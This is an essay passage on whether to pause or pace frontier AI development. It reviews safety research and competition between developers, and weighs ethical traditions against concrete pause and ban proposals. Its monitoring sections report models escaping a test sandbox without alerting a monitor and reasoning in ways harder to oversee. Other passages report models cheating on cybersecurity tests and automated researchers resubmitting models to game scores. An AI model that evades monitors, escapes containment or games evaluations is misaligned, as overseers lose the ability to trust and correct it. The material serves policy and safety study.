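The best recent evidence that safety work can go quickly comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each automated researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to choose its next idea. Five worked on each failure at once, for up to 48 hours. The automated researchers never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues threw out any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

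For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also helped on a test that the automated researchers didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The automated researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the automated researchers, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

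During a pause, developers would have to use a weaker AI to make a stronger one safe, and a second experiment comes closer to testing this. After Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Results like these suggest that a short pause could remove a lot of risk, at least from failures that researchers already know how to measure. Automated researchers have no test to work against for unknown failures. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes testing slow. One automated researcher can run dozens of half-hour trials a day, but only ten three-day trials a month. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

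Automated research could also make people confident in AI systems that are not safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could happen even if the AI doing the research is not trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so humans and machines could miss the same systematic errors. A company would then end its pause wrongly convinced that its next system was safe. Outright cheating was less of a problem in Chen and colleagues' study. They caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of those 39 involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance, though they note that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

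Some researchers think the hardest part of alignment is already over. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that models absorb human values from their training text, and that developers can fail many times and correct their mistakes. Such optimism weakens the case for delay. If a year's work halves the risk, it removes more than 20 percentage points from a 45% risk but only three from a 6% risk.

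Safety knowledge may also come in jumps. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main function (counting positive and negative activations separately), which would make such models far easier to understand than most researchers had believed. Some OpenAI staff called the finding historic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but denies that it shows interpretability will soon be solved. Nobody can schedule such discoveries, so a year of delay may or may not include one.

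### Models that are harder to oversee

Developers often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and that training by reward had not made them materially harder to monitor. But a year later, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

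The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. It also describes a test in which AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

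The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which made up 64% of its total. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox as elsewhere, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The result is more a warning about the trend than a measure of present danger. AISI says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment is not solved, which is why it considers oversight so important.

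Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans partly for this reason. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly. Amodei's extra year or two would cover that period. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to new tests, but those tests covered the same failure in mostly small models, so a fix that passes them may still fail when an agent does something quite different.

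Newer models do not automatically behave better. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study of cheating on cybersecurity tests. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. AISI found no clear link with capability and attributed much of the behaviour to training techniques. This mildly strengthens the case for delay, because developers with more time could change how they train models.

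The monitoring results are evidence against Bostrom's expectation of a burst of late progress. If the strongest systems reason without writing out their steps and behave differently when they detect a monitor, six months with the finished system may teach researchers less than six months with today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) worries more about future models than present ones. If that worry is justified, delaying stronger models gives researchers time and keeps the models they study at a level people can still oversee. Developers can also improve oversight somewhat without a delay. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power.

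### What OpenAI did with its pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its work in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

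In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

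AISI similarly paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests after agents in one of its own tests took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing.

These episodes show that an AI developer and a government laboratory can stop, repair specific weaknesses within weeks and start again. Some of the safety gained from a delay would come from ordinary engineering of this kind. But OpenAI's changes restrict what a badly behaved model can reach and do little to make it behave well. Eleven days is also far too short for research that takes 6 to 18 months, and there is no way to tell whether OpenAI could have made the same changes without stopping. The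 number of escapes over the following year would be better evidence of what the pauses achieved than the company's list of improvements.

### How a delay can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One of the most serious is that computing power and better algorithms accumulate during the pause, so capabilities leap forward when it ends. If available computing power doubles every year, developers will have eight times as much after a three-year ban on large training runs, and society will have had no practice with the models that would have been built in between.

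Anthropic's plan to postpone its next training run by six weeks is a small example of this, because its other research continues in the meantime. Lifland reports an estimate from AI Futures Project's model that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new model to build the next would have a larger effect if kept up throughout the period of fastest progress. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The remedy for stockpiling is therefore to slow research as well as training, and to lift the limits in steps.

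Work may also move to less careful places, such as secret projects, uncooperative states or the military. Bostrom argues that this danger hardly arises when a leading developer uses its own lead to pause, because it is still ahead when it resumes. Two equally advanced countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. An agreement without exemptions for national security would give the military no special advantage. These replies work better for short pauses than for long ones, because a long pause gives a secret project time to catch up.

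A third danger is that a pause may come too early and achieve nothing visible, and people may then refuse to support another when it would be useful. If no disaster follows a warning, the people who gave it may also lose credibility. Amodei's view of 2023 suggests that a pause then might have weakened support for later ones. Supporters can reduce this danger by saying in advance what they hope to learn and publishing what they find. Small delays may also make later ones easier, and Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice.

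A temporary pause may become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but keeps putting off entering the cold water. People may keep postponing the launch even if they are all consistent. If healthy middle-aged people always make the decision, each new group of them will have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition usually prevents endless postponement, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant developer or a worldwide authority. One safeguard is to agree beforehand on the evidence that would end the pause, so that anyone who wants to extend it has to explain what is still missing. But developers will then work towards that evidence, and may produce it without making the system safe.

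### Measurements that would settle the matter

Researchers could measure the rate of safety progress directly, at least for known failures. A company could keep one strong model's capabilities fixed, give safety researchers a year to improve its behaviour, and have outsiders test it every three months on scenarios the researchers had not seen. Further time would clearly be worth having if serious misbehaviour fell from 8% of runs to 4%, then 2%, then 1%, but not if it fell to 5% and stayed there.

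To decide between Amodei's timing and Bostrom's, researchers would need to test methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, on the next. Early delay would be valuable if the methods kept most of their effect, but if researchers had to start again each time, people should save the delay for the end. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models are a modest version of this experiment.

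Another test would have outsiders hide flaws in a model and count how many a safety team found after one month, six months and a year. Repeating AISI's sandbox test on each new model, with and without access to its written reasoning, would show whether oversight was still getting worse.

Experts disagree about how much such tests can prove. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (2026) records disputes over whether a model's behaviour in a staged temptation is meaningful evidence, and over whether training for oversight carries over to real use, since a model might behave well only to get through training. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and humanity can launch superintelligence only once. The tests could still show whether another year reduces known failures. If it doesn't,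 the remaining options are to delay for many years in the hope of a new approach, or to launch at close to the present risk.

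## Whether competition justifies going fast

Even if tests showed that another year of safety work would halve the risk, a developer could refuse to wait because its rivals would not wait. If the most careful developer slows down alone, a less careful one may build the dangerous system first. The careful developer would then have given up its say in what happens, and probably its access to the strong models that safety researchers need to study. So a developer that wants AI to go well may have to go fast, even if it would much prefer that everyone go slowly.

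Governments have another reason to hurry, because they care who holds power afterwards. In its scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. Someone who fears authoritarian control of superintelligence could want to race even against an equally careful rival.

Some invented figures show how the argument can work. Company A is more careful than company B, and whichever leads will build the first superintelligence:

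| | Chance that A leads | Risk if A leads | Risk if B leads | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 60% | 12% | 20% | 15.2% |
| A slows alone | 30% | 6% | 20% | 15.8% |
| Both slow | 50% | 6% | 10% | 8% |

When both race, the total risk is 0.60 × 12% + 0.40 × 20% = 15.2%. If only A slows down, it halves the danger of its own system but also halves its chance of leading, and the total risk rises to 0.30 × 6% + 0.70 × 20% = 15.8%.

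### How little it takes to reverse the answer

The difference between racing and slowing alone is only 0.6 percentage points, so A needs to be very sure of its figures. Changing any one of them slightly makes slowing alone the safer choice:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Slowing alone is safer if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of leading after it slows | 30% | above 34% |
| A's risk when it races | 12% | above 13% |
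| B's risk, whatever A does | 20% | below 18% |
| B's risk once A has slowed | 20% | below about 19% |
| Chance that B follows A's example | 0% | above about 8% |

Changes in the other direction strengthen the case for racing. If B were reckless enough to carry a 40% risk, slowing alone would raise the total risk from 23.2% to 29.8%.

A's chance of still leading after it slows is especially uncertain, because followers learn from leaders. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the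 claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than it fears.

The example also has an implication that companies rarely mention, which is that competition excuses only the more careful company, and only while the other one refuses to stop. If B slowed while A kept racing, the total would be between 10% and 12%, whoever led. So if B cares only about the total, it should slow down whatever A does, and then A should slow down too, because 8% is lower than anything it could achieve by racing. But B may want to win for other reasons, or may believe that it is the careful one. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said the company was caught in the race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. If every developer believes it is the only responsible one, most of them will be wrong, but all of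 them will race.

### Thin ice and stag hunts

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in Time in 2023 that AI differs from a classic arms race, in which a country that builds more weapons than its enemy can at least win the war. The winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so hurrying can be against a competitor's own interest. Whether hurrying is a mistake depends on how much safety improves when development slows, how far one developer's safety work protects everyone else, how bad it is to come second, and how rivals respond.

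Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI competition to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace's preferred comparison is a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person wants to sprint because Bob might sprint and would do it less carefully. This comparison fits the views of people who fear extinction above all, since everyone would fall in together and nobody would be much worse off if Bob arrived first. Sprinting looks less foolish if Bob would use the riches to enslave the others.

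She adds that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, though researchers and investors care a great deal. When a developer warns that losing would be a disaster, one should ask who it would be a disaster for.

Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) gives an example with two countries. If your country hurries and builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%, and if neither hurries, it is 10%. When the rival is going to hurry, your country should hurry too, because that lowers the risk and leads to a better world if things go well. When the rival holds back, hurrying raises the risk from 10% to 50%, an increase that may far outweigh the value of winning.

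Carlsmith's example is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people often call AI competition. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their places, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. Each will stay if the others do and leave if they leave.

Which game the countries are in depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose a future led by your country is worth 1, a future led by the rival is worth v, and a shared future is worth the average of the two. Holding back together is then worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, while hurrying alone is worth 0.5, so restraint is better if v is above about 0.11. Even if you thought a rival-led future was only an eighth as good as one led by your country, you would still prefer to hold back if the rival did too. But if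 both countries think the other's victory would be worth nothing, each will race even if the other waits, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt, a country that announces its rival will certainly cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat. But he also describes a situation worse than either game, in which one player doesn't believe in the danger from AI at all. That player will hurry regardless, and wouldn't even want an agreement under which everyone slowed down.

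### Slowing alone and slowing together

A leading developer can pause by using up its lead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but the pause may be very short if everyone is racing. A developer can also drop out and accept that it will fall behind. It might do so because the risk is too high, because it refuses to destroy humanity even if someone else will, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would.

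Dropping out does not by itself make the other racers safer, but a company that drops out can still publish safety research. In the invented example, suppose A quits, so B is certain to lead, and A's research cuts B's risk from 20% to 15%. The total risk is then 15%, slightly lower than if A had raced. That reduction is optimistic, because B would have to use the research and A would have to do it without the strongest models.

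Collective restraint is easiest within one country. A regulator can demand evidence of safety from every company without building any AI itself, as aviation authorities certify planes without making them. Carlsmith sees much greater difficulties between hostile countries. Inspectors can find a data centre but can hardly prove that nobody is secretly developing better algorithms. He cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a cheater with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. To judge whether a system is safe, inspectors may also need to see secrets that its owner fears will reach the other side.

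He still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, when extra alignment research would help most. His two main worries about trying are that enforcement could concentrate power dangerously and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. These risks are real and are reasons to choose the form of restraint carefully, but they don't show that a company has to race in the meantime.

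### "Someone else will do it"

Consequentialists accept this excuse when it is true, because they judge an act by the difference it makes. But they must also count the indirect effects of racing, which may include attracting investors to the field, training people who later join B, and leading B to skip tests it would otherwise have run. A could also race while lobbying for a law that binds everybody, or slow down for a few months and see whether B responds. A company that compares only racing with slowing down alone may miss a better option.

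Many duty-based ethicists deny that a wrong is excused at all by the fact that someone else would have committed it. For example, a thief who takes an unlocked car has no right to keep it just because another thief would have taken it.

As the earlier case of the two assassins suggested, the existence of a rival can still help justify A's actions if A lowers the risk to the people it endangers. This justification is much narrower than the slogan because it covers only as much speed as A needs to stay ahead of B, it lapses if B stops, and B cannot use it. It also does not mean that the people at risk have consented. If A and B each cite the other as a reason to go fast, humanity faces a 15.2% risk when it could have faced 8%, and neither company accepts responsibility for the difference, though a duty-based ethicist can blame both.

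Virtue ethicists ask how racing affects the character of those who race. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, a critical essay by a veteran AI researcher, Goertzel (2026) writes that people, companies and nations become grandiose and self-protective when they struggle over limited resources, and that this has happened to him. He also thinks people tell themselves stories that hide how far they have drifted from their own standards. If he is right, racing now in order to be careful later is riskier than it looks. A company that spends five years rewarding speed will have promoted the people who are good at it, and they may be the ones who have to decide whether to stop.

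AI developers may have a duty to seek agreement even where acting alone would fail. Kant thought that people who live without common laws, and so cannot rely on one another's restraint, are obliged to accept laws that bind them all. AI developers are in a similar position. The universal-law test already pointed to a duty to work for restraint, and the fact that rivals won't stop is a reason to look for a way to stop them, not a reason to leave things as they are. A company can say publicly that it would slow down if others did, let outsiders check its claims, and support laws that would bind it too.

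Consequentialists have their own reason to agree, because an agreement removes nearly half the risk in the example. However, companies cannot simply arrange one among themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A company can no longer use the race as an excuse if it lobbies against rules that would end the race.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

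In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached specified capability levels, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that keeping the promise could have meant stopping while competitors carried on. The company dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

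The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes the competition argument almost exactly as stated above. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do much to make AI safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

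In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections Anthropic had planned might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

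Anthropic says it will still delay in two cases. If it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors close to the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. These conditions follow the logic of the example, in which A should slow down if it can keep its lead or if B slows down too. But they don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation people fear most and probably the most likely one.

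Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". One can defend the change as honest, because it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it under pressure. But the company also gave up a benefit of the promise, since rivals have much more reason to trust a firm that will pause even at a loss than one that will pause only when it is safe to do so.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's central charge that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the organisers also accused the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

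Warning about a technology while racing to build it is not in itself a contradiction, since a careful company that followed the competition argument would do both. The accusation about lobbying is more serious, if it is accurate, because it concerns the duty to seek agreement. In The National, the physicist Max Tegmark makes another serious complaint, that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as its "competitive advantage". Mint confirms that the company's stock-market filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next. A company that raced only because it had to would presumably describe this cycle to investors as a danger as well as an asset. The signatories included people who want AI to go faster, so their agreement about Anthropic is weak evidence about the right pace.

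### Companies agree, governments refuse

Support for pacing had been growing inside the companies for months. In July, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that employees were asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

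Amodei's main rivals backed his essay within days of its publication on 12 September. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

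The US government did not join the calls for a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, writes that President Trump told reporters whoever wins with AI wins. KPBS quotes him calling the proposals part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Grace disputes the assumption behind his remark about winning.

China's response was also hostile, but for a different reason. In his essay, Amodei had called for both cooperation with China and continued limits on selling it advanced chips. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" and said that all parties should work together on AI, but did not offer to slow down.

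The Chinese complaint has some merit, because it is hard to ask a rival to trust you while you try to keep it permanently behind. Amodei could answer that the United States can slow down safely only because it has a lead. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is too far behind for pacing to threaten Western dominance, whereas KPBS notes that Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures. If Alberto is right, the United States can give up some of its lead and has much less need for an agreement before it starts slowing down.

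### Signs that rivals would follow

There is some evidence that AI companies copy one another's restraint. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months of its 2023 policy. Altman also matched the promise about evaluators almost at once. But a company gives up little by publishing a policy, admitting evaluators does not slow anything down, and Musk gave up nothing with his three words.

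A more convincing sign would be a company delaying a valuable model because a competitor had delayed one. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run gives others the opportunity to do this. A company may also delay because its model isn't ready or because of an accident, so it would have to say beforehand that it will wait as long as its competitor does, and let evaluators confirm that it has. It would be a bad sign if rivals used the six weeks to move their own launches forward.

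Companies could also publish matching promises of restraint, each to take effect once the others comply. But if a promise depends on every competitor, one hold-out can cancel it. If there are five competitors and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, all five will comply only 59% of the time. Promises that took effect in stages, with more restraint as more companies joined, would depend less on any one company.

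The best evidence from China would be a willingness to declare its largest data centres and admit inspectors if the United States did the same. If Chinese releases slowed after an American slowdown, that would be harder to interpret, since it might only mean that there was less to copy, though it would make the world safer either way. China might accept limits even if it does not share American fears about losing control of AI. Carlsmith points out that a country might do so to stop its rival from gaining military supremacy.

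The more dangerous a rival is, the more evidence a careful company needs that the rival will follow if it slows down first. In the example, A should slow down first if there is more than about an 8% chance that B will follow. If B's risk is 40%, and slowing down would halve it, the chance that B will follow has to be almost 40%, and a company that reckless is probably the least likely to follow.

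## How the traditions judge four concrete policies

The proposals that governments and companies were debating in late 2026 would restrict different kinds of work and end under different conditions. Someone who accepts the general case for delay can therefore still reject every one of them.

### Removing barriers

The Trump administration's policy is the closest real example of going as fast as possible. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects regulation the administration considers too burdensome and rules out compulsory licences for new models. *Becoming Ungovernable* reports that in March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a single federal standard to override AI laws passed by four states. Congress had already refused twice to override such laws. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, defends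 speed by listing what people would lose under a ban, including medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families.

This policy imposes no restriction, so it has no condition for ending. It lasts until a later government reverses it, perhaps after an accident.

Few of its defenders want no checks at all. In June President Trump signed an order that lets developers choose to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, wants businesses to adopt AI quickly and thinks a licensing agency would hold too much power. But in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* he concedes that leaving the industry alone is also unlikely to work, now that models can find ways into the software that runs banks and power plants.

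### Pacing

Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes a law for frontier companies only, with five parts that Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
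- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, much as bank examiners do.
- For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- Companies could not go beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no figures.

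The waiting period ends after a fixed time, even if researchers have learned nothing, while the limits on capability lift only when safety catches up. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would gain humanity 84 days. By the same calculation, the legal version would gain a year to a year and a half, close to the extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Both figures are correct only if no other progress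 happens during the waits.

Other critics doubt the mechanism. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, two researchers at the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to tell whether a model will be dangerous, so regulators might give risky work "a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did almost none of what the essay recommends. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could fix the problem of self-classification, but they would have to judge danger with the same unreliable tests as everyone else.

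### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could go on using existing models. Since better algorithms could still make small training runs more powerful, the coalition would restrict some research too, and nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip, outside a monitored site. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

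The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, wants a similar moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he endorses a condition that the public, as well as scientists, must support going ahead. The requirement for public support matters to duty-based ethicists because proving that a system is safe does not give developers permission to launch it.

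### A statutory ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Sanders and Casar first said the ban would cover systems that match human abilities. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers systems that surpass people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

The bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that leading models already have these traits by the sponsors' own account, so the ban would reach well beyond superintelligence. It also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. A risk ethicist can reply that drunk-driving laws also punish people for creating risk, even when no one is harmed, but the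 objection about breadth is harder to answer.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules, after which companies would need a charter (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Neither condition depends on whether AI has become safer. The pause could end before researchers had learned anything if the department were set up quickly, or last for years if Congress withheld money for staff. According to The Standard, nobody could modify or fine-tune the covered systems during the pause. That would seem to rule out retraining a model to make it safer, even though making AI safer is much of the reason for pausing.

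Only Congress could end the permanent ban, by repealing it. Even so, that might be easier than ending the conditional treaty's international halt, which would presumably require rival countries to agree.

### The verdicts and what they assume

Each row below gives one version of a tradition, with the factual assumption that its verdicts depend on most.

| View | Remove barriers | Pacing | International halt | Permanent ban | Factual assumption |
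|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism for people alive today | No | Yes | For some years, not decades | No | The risk is high and safety work removes about 10% of it a year |
| The same view | Yes | No | No | No | Safety work removes only about 1% a year |
| Consequentialism that counts future generations | No | Better than nothing | Yes | No | A halt lowers the total risk, and somebody can end it |
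| Duty-based, stressing consent | No | Only while a worse rival would go ahead | Yes | Yes, until people agree to a launch | A launch could kill people who never accepted the risk |
| Duty-based, stressing freedom and rescue | Yes | No | No | No | AI endangers mainly those who choose to use it |
| Virtue ethics, stressing adventure | Yes | No | No | No | People can recover from failures |
| Virtue ethics, stressing humility | No | Yes | If people use the time to learn | Doubtful | People judge better when technology changes more slowly |
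| Justice, priority to those with least time left | Yes | Short waits only | No | No | AI would defeat ageing, and the poor would get the treatment |
| Justice, priority to equal liberty | No | Yes | If it creates no lasting monopoly | Only if nothing milder prevents tyranny | A fast launch would give a few people lasting power |
| Risk ethics, fair exchange | No | If everyone shares the benefits | Until a treaty guarantees shares | No | Most people now bear the risk with no promised benefit |
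| Risk ethics, avoiding the worst case | No | Too weak | Yes | Yes | Humanity faces no equally bad danger without superintelligence |

The two rows on people alive today involve no ethical disagreement, and a year of good measurements of safety progress could lead their supporters to agree. The two duty-based rows are also closer than they look. Supporters of both start from a right against interference but disagree about whether a frontier model is more like a book or a bomb. Someone could hold one view about protein-design software and the other about superintelligence.

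Other disagreements within a tradition would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts about AI. For example, people who give priority to the worst off may still disagree about whether an old person or a child is worse off.

The ban has fewer supporters than the halt, mainly because it gives up the benefits permanently. One of its supporters, the OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, grants that superintelligence could go "extremely right" but does not think people should play such games (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). His argument rests on risk aversion and seems to support a long halt about as well as a permanent ban.

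### Where the traditions agree

Almost every version of these traditions supports testing dangerous systems before deployment. A Kantian wants developers to know and disclose the risks they impose on others, and a virtue ethicist would call it negligent not to look for them. Consequentialists agree because a test takes little time compared with the harm it might prevent. In the earlier example of a system with a possible fatal flaw, a year-long study was worthwhile if it had at least an 8% chance of finding the flaw. A one-month test would need only about a 0.7% chance.

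There is less agreement on what to do once a system fails. The June order does not require companies to submit their models at all. Amodei and the sponsors of the ban bill would let regulators block a model that fails. The international agreement goes further, on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, so no regulator could responsibly approve it.

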